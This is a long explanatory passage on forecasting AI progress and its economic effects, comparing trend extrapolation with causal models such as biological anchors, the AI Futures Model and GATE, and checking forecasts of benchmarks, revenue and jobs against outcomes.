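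Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis posted in November, allowed for errors in the measurements of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people timed were unusually fast or slow. This is because multiplying every horizon by the same number does not change the doubling time. However, METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

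Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is also not equally hard at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed that easy range between the release of GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, which must have made progress look faster than it was. But this doesn't explain the recent pace, which is all beyond the easy range. By METR's January figures, the horizon went from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in nine months, a doubling every 3.7 months.

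METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports continued exponential growth in some abilities and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

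A forecaster can therefore predict the trend line correctly and still misjudge what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task time horizons inferred from models' capability scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months, but Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI is widening. The comparison mixes different tasks and ways of judging success, so the exact ratios mean little, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to method alone.

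### Eight curves, six months ahead

The fairest available comparison of trend lines is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It used four measures: Epoch's capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the early data, scored their forecasts of later models, then added the next model to the data and repeated. The main score was the forecast error over the following six months.

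One curve was a single straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems in writing before answering. A third was a line that could bend once. The other five accelerated, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

The pair of lines did best overall on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. The single straight line did best on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not trained for. But WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

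The winning curve is a naive baseline plus one causal idea, much like the Phillips curve in inflation forecasting. But that idea came from hindsight. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so nobody extending trends at the start of that year could have given such models their own line. The test shows that a forecaster who started a new trend after noticing the new method would have done well, but not that anyone could have foreseen the jump.

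The test also does not settle how fast AI will improve in future. Several accelerating curves did nearly equally well on each measure, and Epoch AI says it cannot pin down a growth rate. None of the eight curves levels off, so the test could not have favoured one that does. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so companies can train on them automatically.

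### Has the curve already bent?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit a plateau as well as they fit endless growth. They fitted a logistic S-curve to task time horizons by release date, using the 15 models up to November 2025 that were each the best at release. In the best fit, the midpoint, where growth stops speeding up, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

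Ge and colleagues also explain why growth might look exponential and still end. Suppose a model's ability is the product of several components, each following its own S-curve. As one component levels off, the next grows steeply, so the product keeps climbing. Growth stops when no new component arrives. In their two-component version, the basic model reached the midpoint of its curve in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its midpoint in June 2026. Extending the exponential is therefore a bet that breakthroughs will keep coming. Ge and colleagues accept that this bet is reasonable, and say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rival one.

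The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so the S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. The way the curves were fitted and scored favours the S-curve. METR fitted the logarithm of the minutes, so missing by a factor of two counted the same for an old AI model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted raw minutes, so the last few models decided the result, and they scored the fit on the same data they had used to make it. They acknowledge both problems.

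A midpoint in June 2025 also implies that the curve levels off at roughly 200 minutes, twice the best horizon at that time. METR estimated a horizon of 289 minutes on the same set of tasks for Opus 4.5, which was released in late November 2025 and was not in the data used to fit the curve. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the next model to appear had proved the forecast wrong. He compared it with official projections that have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that solar construction would level off. Data from a technology's early growth rarely determine where its S-curve will level off.

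Alexander proposes that people who have no model of what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *t*) chance of lasting another *t* years. The AI trend is seven years old if counted from 2019, when the current era of ever-larger models began, so the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

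The answer depends on when the trend began. The faster pace dates from 2024, and the same rule gives a two-year-old trend a 50% chance of changing within two years. The rule also can't be used to predict whether the pace would then rise or fall. It is useful for checking claims of a plateau that include no mechanism, but it is a weak basis for a forecast.

### Biological anchors: a date from compute

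The best-known structural forecast of AI is *Biological Anchors*, which Cotra wrote in 2020 to estimate when someone could train an AI as capable as a person. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews its method and record. The first step was to estimate how much computation the training would require. Nobody knew, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, such as the computing capacity of a human brain or the total computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history.

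Next she estimated how fast effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, would grow. Spending, the price of chips and algorithmic progress all contribute. The last step is a division. If the target is F, the starting point F₀ and yearly growth a constant factor g, then

years needed = log(F/F₀) / log(g)

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was in the 2050s, which most forecasters now consider far too late. The biological guesses, which critics mostly attacked, had little effect on that date. At Cotra's growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold error in the compute target moves the date by less than two years.

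The growth rate mattered far more. Effective compute actually grew 10.7-fold a year, according to a 2025 comparison by John Crox that used Epoch's data. The rows below assume a gap of twelve orders of magnitude (a factor of 10¹²) and correct one input at a time. The 2.8 figure for raw compute follows from the other two assumed numbers.

| Yearly growth in raw compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute | Years to cross the gap |
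|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× (assumed) | 1.3× (assumed) | 3.6× | 22 |
| 3.6× (actual) | 1.3× (assumed) | 4.7× | 18 |
| 2.8× (assumed) | 3.0× (actual) | 8.3× | 13 |
| 3.6× (actual) | 3.0× (actual) | 10.7× | 12 |

Correcting the assumption about algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten extra years. Cotra wrote at the time that she had spent the least effort on this input. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She then assumed slower progress because she reasoned that researchers can improve a narrow benchmark faster than general ability. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where easy gains remain, than on old ones.

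A range for that input would have warned readers that the forecast was uncertain. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for its core variables instead of distributions. The model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical median. Its equations held up well, and correcting one or two numbers gives an answer close to current opinion, which Alexander counts in favour of causal forecasting. But because the answer depended so heavily on those numbers, the model's 2020 forecast was no better than its weakest guess.

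### Models in which AI speeds up research

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model by letting AI contribute to its own improvement. As he later summarized in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. Adding this loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox got 2030 from the same model using Epoch's growth rates.

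In an invented example of the feedback loop between AI and research, effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year towards a target twelve orders of magnitude away. AI does not speed up research for the first eight orders, and after that the pace doubles with each further order. The first eight take 14 years. The last four take 2.4 years instead of the 7.2 they would have needed at the old pace, so the target is reached in year 17 instead of year 22. Someone extending the trend at any time in the first 14 years would have fitted the data perfectly and predicted a date five years too late. Those 14 years of data contain no information about how strong the feedback will be.

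The most detailed model of this kind is the *AI Futures Model* (2025), built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones, beginning with the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The model takes projections of compute and staff, combines training compute and software efficiency into effective compute, and converts that into the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The labour AI adds, together with compute for experiments and skill at choosing them, determines how fast software improves. Better software raises effective compute, and the calculation repeats.

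This still leaves open how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the group has to get that from a trend. At first it used METR's horizon. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Two of the main reasons were that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. The structural model therefore still depends on a choice between a fast and a slow trend.

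In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers) as alternatives to the horizon. In the simplest version of the uplift forecast, Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, assumed that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every 5 months, and set the level for an Automated Coder at 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

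The estimate of present uplift is the weak point. An earlier METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in a survey, probably an overestimate.

| Present uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
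| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.6 months | June 2027 |

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weak evidence because the same person chose the parameters for all three, and the group concedes that its members may have leaned towards their existing views. After adjusting for what the model omits, the forecasters' final medians for the same milestone were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, whose 90th percentile was 2070. Forecasters using the same equations can reach very different dates, and they choose among them largely by judgement.

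### Grading AI 2027

The same group is better known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence, with many numbers that readers could check later. The year in the title was the group's single most likely one, but their median dates were later.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario had forecast that by mid-2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would be 85%, but it was 74.5%. The estimated speed-up of AI research was also behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of its starting value.

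On METR's time horizon measure, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the scenario's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published graph's curve, which contained an error. Elaborate models have more places for such mistakes, and Lifland had allowed for them by setting his own median at 2030, later than the model's December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

In July, after new data arrived, the group revised its estimate of the overall pace of progress to about 75% of the scenario's. In August it put the figure at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it used and how it combined them. It had dropped some older predictions by then, so the two gradings are not strictly comparable. The group graded its own predictions, but it published both the predictions and the scoring. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress, while most other forecasts underestimated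 it, and Todd judged the scenario to be among the most accurate.

A forecaster can still use a detailed scenario that turns out too fast or too slow by a steady factor, by rescaling it. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Rescaling is also trend extrapolation, applied to progress through the scenario's causal story.

### A surprise in November 2026

Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data in the autumn of 2026. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, but at Anthropic's request it left out most of the evidence it had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible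 range of 1.3 to 3 times. It found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%, even with the most aggressive set of parameters, Kokotajlo's.

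They responded by presenting simple extrapolations alongside a corrected version of the model. All of them forecast the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Linear trend in AI's research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
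| Exponential trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up gained per point of Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| A small feedback model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 (median) |

To filter the model, they ran it many times with parameters drawn from the old ranges and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. This is a legitimate way to learn from evidence if the equations are right, but it discards more than 96% of the runs and keeps those with the most extreme parameters. If the model missed because an equation was wrong, the filter will hide the error by keeping runs with odd values for the other parameters. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2-fold in May 2026, the dates moved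 later, because going from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold in six months is slower growth than most of the filtered runs had shown. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the original miss but reached no firm conclusion.

The six rows rely heavily on the same evidence from one company, so they are not independent forecasts. If progress had sped up only 1.3-fold, which is within METR's range, the result would have been much less unlikely under the model. Still, all the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all office work will arrive before 2028.

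Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's report but objects to that second forecast. He argues that METR studied the automation of AI research, while people who forecast later dates mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that outdoes experts in every field. That step may need data from outside AI companies, and an internal study of one company can't show how hard those data are to get. He also suspects that compute for experiments, as distinct from training, caused part of the acceleration. If so, AI caused less of the acceleration, and the feedback is weaker than a 1.7-fold speed-up implies.

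### What a trend line cannot foresee

A trend in capabilities does not show why the pace of progress doubled, but a causal model at least lets a forecaster work backwards from the result. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, did this for METR's estimate. Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. With Epoch's figures, effective compute normally grows about 10.8-fold a year, and doubling the pace means 10.8², or 117-fold. Training compute still contributes 3.6-fold, so algorithms must improve 32-fold instead of the usual 3-fold, which is 3.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, and she allows for 2 to 3.

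Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of compute for experiments is fixed, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The two figures are encouragingly close, though Cotra calls her number very uncertain, and such self-reports have been too high before.

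Using the loop in his model, Davidson took METR's finding as strong evidence that better AI adds more research labour than he had thought. The finding also rules out the strictest view of compute as a bottleneck, since extra labour has already doubled the pace. A shortage of experiments could still slow progress later, so he moved his dates for automated research much earlier but raised his probability of a runaway acceleration only moderately.

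Limits on inputs work in the other direction. If a shortage of power, chips or money halved the yearly growth of raw compute from 3.6-fold to 1.8-fold, effective compute would take 1.4 years to grow tenfold instead of 1.0, even if algorithms kept improving at the same pace. A trend line would show the slowdown only after it had happened. In their February grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo extended the scenario at 65% of its pace, which put the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

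Tasks that AI still does badly can matter more than either. Suppose AI makes 80% of a research project ten times as fast but leaves the other 20%, choosing what to study and judging unclear results, as slow as before. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08 of its former time, a 3.6-fold speed-up, and even infinitely fast AI on the first part would give no more than 5-fold. A trend line through scores on checkable tasks would keep rising despite this limit. METR's November results on judgement suggest that this is already a problem, though tasks that are slow with one year's models may be fast with the next year's.

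### Matching the method to the question

For a benchmark score or a task time horizon a few months ahead, extending the recent trend is hard to beat. It needs little estimation and can start from the newest model. In Epoch's test, trends that were restarted after a known change of method gave good forecasts six months out. The choice between trends also matters less over short periods. The table compares a four-month doubling time with a seven-month one from the same starting point.

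| Forecast horizon | Ratio between the two forecasts |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 5.9 |
| 3 years | 14 |

Six months out, the trends differ by less than the uncertainty in a single measurement of a leading model. By three years, the gap between them is larger than any other source of uncertainty, and the past record can't show which pace will hold. A forecaster looking that far ahead has to ask what is driving the trend and whether it can continue, which requires at least a rough model of compute, algorithms and feedback. The model should use wide ranges for its fastest-growing inputs, since errors in those inputs made the biological anchors forecast fail. Its forecast for the next six months should also be close to the trend's. If it isn't, someone should find out why before trusting the later years.

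Predicting the date of a milestone that no benchmark measures, such as the automation of research, always requires a causal assumption to connect the trend to the event. It is useful to compute several simple versions of the forecast, as Lifland and colleagues did in November, and see which assumption explains the gap between the earliest and latest dates.

Only a causal model can estimate how much a cap on training compute would slow AI, and the same is true of the effects of a new tax or law. The biological anchors would have been a poor guide to the date of human-level AI, but their basic equation still gives a sensible first estimate of the delay, which is the number of years of normal growth needed to replace the compute lost to the cap. The larger unknown is how much of the loss researchers would make up with better algorithms, and nobody has yet tried such a cap.

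## AI's economic effects: growth models, revenue trends and past rates

AI's effect on the economy depends on more than what AI models can do. Companies also have to buy the models and reorganize work around them, and customers have to want more of whatever gets cheaper. Growth forecasters can draw on more than a century of data, which forecasters of AI capabilities lack, but their causal models produce very different estimates. In one well-known estimate, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to yearly growth, while in another, productivity grows by more than 18% a year.

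### Two percent a year

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the late 19th century, which doubles it roughly every 35 years. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time, but none raised the long-run growth rate. The economist Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that extending the trend of 1880 to 1929 gives nearly the right level for 1987, despite the Depression and a world war.

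This 2% baseline already includes the effects of major inventions, so a forecaster who adds AI's expected gain to it is assuming that AI comes on top of the usual flow of new technology. If AI's gains mostly replace those that earlier kinds of software used to supply, growth stays at about 2%.

Forecasts of total output also depend on population, which is growing slowly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect output to grow 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

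Almost four years after ChatGPT's release, AI has not visibly changed the growth trend, so a forecast of no change has held up well. In May 2026, Oxford Economics' *US AI tracker* (2026) described AI's effects on overall US productivity and the labour market as mostly muted, and in October Todd still saw no large effect on output or employment. Output per hour is a better guide than total output, because building a data centre adds to total output whether or not its chips ever make anyone more productive.

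### Acemoglu's multiplication

The economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates the effect with one multiplication:

gain in productivity = share of output from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or output relative to the labour and capital used to make it. Acemoglu started from research suggesting that AI could help with about 20% of the economy's tasks. Based on a study of computer vision, he assumed that using AI would be profitable within ten years for only 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with AI assistants suggested a 27% saving on labour, which makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

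The arithmetic is hard to fault for small changes, so the disagreement is about the inputs. The first row below is Acemoglu's estimate, and each later row changes one more input.

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Added growth per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.07 |
| Companies use AI for every task it can help with | 20% | 14.4% | 0.28 |
| The cost saving also doubles | 20% | 28.8% | 0.56 |
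| AI can also help with twice as many tasks | 40% | 28.8% | 1.1 |

Other published estimates are mostly higher. Karger and colleagues cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points a year using different assumptions about adoption and the share of tasks worth automating. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 2023 estimates of 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek.

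Adoption already looks faster than Acemoglu assumed. According to Todd, workers used AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with the 4% most forecasters had expected and the 4.6% Acemoglu allowed for a whole decade. Todd's and Acemoglu's figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Acemoglu's is a share of output and some AI assistance saves nothing. If they did, and each task became 14.4% cheaper, the formula would already give a gain of 0.8%.

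Nobody could detect an extra 0.07 points of yearly productivity growth in the national accounts. If yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the extra 0.07 points would take (2 × 1.5/0.07)² years, or more than 1,800, to equal two standard errors. An extra 0.5 points would take 36 years, and an extra 1.5 points about four. Economists can therefore use official statistics to test a forecast of explosive growth fairly quickly, but not to tell modest forecasts apart.

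### What GATE adds

Acemoglu's formula counts a one-time saving, leaving out what people do with the savings and any effect of AI on research. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation model designed to include both. In the model, investment buys computing power and research, computing power lets AI take over tasks, automated tasks raise output, and part of the extra output is reinvested.

In GATE, a dollar buys H × S units of effective compute, where H is the efficiency of hardware and S that of software. Research raises both. For hardware,

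growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is research spending, θ sets the scale and λ says how much extra spending helps. If φ is positive, discoveries get harder to make as the technology improves, and if it is negative they get easier. Software follows an equation of the same form. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only new purchases.

The feedback depends on the size of λ relative to φ. If we assume for simplicity that research spending rises in proportion to efficiency, the growth rate is proportional to H^(λ−φ). In the table, efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year.

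| Year | λ − φ = −0.5 | λ − φ = 0 | λ − φ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 30 | 6.3 | 20 | 256 |

In the first column progress slows forever, and in the last it becomes infinite in year 40. After five years the columns are nearly the same, so a short record is little help in telling which one applies. GATE avoids infinities by setting physical limits on efficiency, raising chip prices when companies try to buy too many at once, and capping total computation based on the heat it gives off.

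The other big input is how much human work AI can replace. In a standard growth equation, output per person grows in the long run at a/(1 − α), where a is the rate of technical improvement and α is the weight of capital in production. Capital raises output, some of which is invested in more capital, so a larger α means faster growth. With a = 1.2% and α = 0.4, growth is the familiar 2% a year. If machines do a share f of labour's tasks, α rises to α + f(1 − α).

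| Share of labour's tasks automated | Weight of capital | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 2.0% |
| 25% | 0.55 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 4.0% |
| 90% | 0.94 | 20% |
| All | 1.00 | no limit |

So automating half of all work only doubles growth, and most of the acceleration comes from automating the last tenth. These rates apply only after capital has built up, which could take decades. The equation assumes that buyers can switch fairly easily away from whatever stays expensive. If they can't, the remaining human tasks hold growth back more. GATE also lets users add a factor in fixed supply, such as land. If that factor accounted for 10% of output, growth in this example could never exceed 12%.

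GATE is better suited to "what if" questions than to forecasting. It assumes a planner who invests perfectly, unless the user switches on uncertainty, and it leaves out new kinds of tasks, data shortages and all productivity growth unrelated to AI. Some of its inputs can be measured, though. Companies could report which tasks AI finishes without help, and economists could check whether spending shifts towards work that AI can't do, as it would if that work were a bottleneck. METR's study of Anthropic is early evidence on the research loop, but it covers a single company in the industry where AI helps most.

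Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to find out which of these inputs experts disagree about. Respondents forecast US growth, first without assuming any particular rate of AI progress and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. The median for the first forecast was 2.5% a year in every group, slightly above the official baselines. In the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, experts forecast only about 4%. The survey found that people disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve, which Cunningham had argued was the main disagreement. No past case can settle what the economic effects would be.

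### The AI Digest survey

Some economic forecasts can already be checked. In the winter of 2024–25, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked readers to forecast several measures for the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes. Where the table shows two starting values, the second includes o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

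| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
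| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but badly on public concern and revenue, the two measures of AI's effect outside the laboratory. They expected public concern to grow about fivefold, and a no-change forecast would have been much closer. Their revenue forecasts were too low by almost half, though a no-change forecast would have been much worse. Only 58% of the 111 usable 80% ranges for revenue contained the outcome, compared with 87% for RE-Bench.

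The respondents forecast too little revenue even though half of them expected machines that beat people at every task by 2030. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

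### Would a trend line have done better?

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. These figures allow a rough test of simple forecasting rules. The forecasts below are in billions of dollars and use only the growth that a forecaster could have seen at the time.

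| Rule | Start of 2025, forecasting a year ahead | Start of 2026, forecasting August |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.5 | 30 |
| Average growth since the start of 2024 | 20 | 69 |
| Growth over the latest year | 20 | 79 |
| Outcome | 30 | 105 |

Extending the latest growth rate was more accurate than the survey's median of $16 billion, even though the survey's figure also included xAI. The extrapolated forecast was still a third too low in the first test and a quarter too low in the second. The most recent year was a better guide than the longer average, as it was for AI capabilities.

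The superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, expected AI revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. That would be a threefold rise from January's $30 billion, a little slower than growth in 2024 and much slower than in 2025. By July, revenue had already reached $100 billion by Todd's count, and Axios (2026) reported an estimate of about $120 billion that month. Extending the growth of 2025 would have given about $140 billion for the end of the year, which requires revenue to rise by only a third after August. Todd's forecast of $225 billion requires it to more than double in the same months, and he thinks the forecast may be too high. Even the AI 2027 scenario was too low, with the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion.

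A trend line that forecast well for two years is weak evidence, since one surge in demand for AI coding tools probably explains much of the 2026 result. The revenue figures are also rough, because when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue while OpenAI counts only its own share.

Forecasters who expected a slowdown have also been too early. Epoch AI found that a plain exponential fitted each company's revenue almost perfectly, but a version in which Anthropic's growth slowed in July 2025 fitted somewhat better. If that slower growth had continued, Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI in December 2026. It was already well ahead by the end of July 2026, at a reported $65 billion against a little over $40 billion. You and Bye see new signs of slowing. The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then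 took about four months to double again.

A base rate from other companies would have done worse than any of the growth rules. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year, so a forecast based on their record would have been less than $60 billion for the end of 2026. That record will probably be a useful guide again at some point. You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. Growth has to slow before then unless AI transforms the economy, but it isn't possible to tell when from the revenue figures alone.

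Many of the panel's other economic forecasts run to 2030 or beyond and are more cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the capacity of the largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or about 17% a year. The median expert also expected leading AI companies' stock-market or investor value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million over about five years.

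### Exposed jobs and lost jobs

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With other researchers, they judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and on descriptions of the work and applied it to 702 occupations.

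More than a decade later, the United States has many more jobs than in 2013 and lower unemployment. Frey and Osborne did not forecast how many jobs would disappear, and said so, but many readers took the 47% that way. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the later studies of generative AI. For example, Cunningham's list includes Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate that AI exposes 300 million jobs worldwide, but Goldman Sachs also estimated that AI would replace only 7% of US jobs.

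An occupation's exposure to AI is a poor forecast of job losses because it leaves out how demand responds to price. Suppose AI lets each worker in an occupation produce 25% more, and the price falls to match. If demand is not very sensitive to price, with an elasticity of 0.5, employers need about 11% fewer workers. With an elasticity of 1.5, they need about 12% more, even though the occupation is equally exposed.

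Researchers have found some effects in narrower groups. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, cited by Karger and colleagues, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Danish data show a similar fall, but it was not strongly linked to which companies had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. A third study found that the overall mix of occupations had hardly changed. Exposure scores may therefore help researchers decide where to look first, even though they can't give the total effect.

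Forecasters of beginner hiring have to choose between assuming that the current rate will persist and assuming that it will return to normal. People with up to a year of experience made up 15% of new hires at 15 large technology companies in both 2019 and 2023, but only about 7% when LEAP asked its panel in late 2025. The median expert forecast almost no change by 2040, at 7.8%, while superforecasters expected a partial recovery to 10%. The right answer depends on whether AI or a weak job market caused the fall, and panelists mentioned both in their written explanations.

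Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. More than three of those years remain. So far, a forecast of no change has been much more accurate, but that would also be true if unemployment were to rise quickly near the end of the period.

### Interest rates as a forecast

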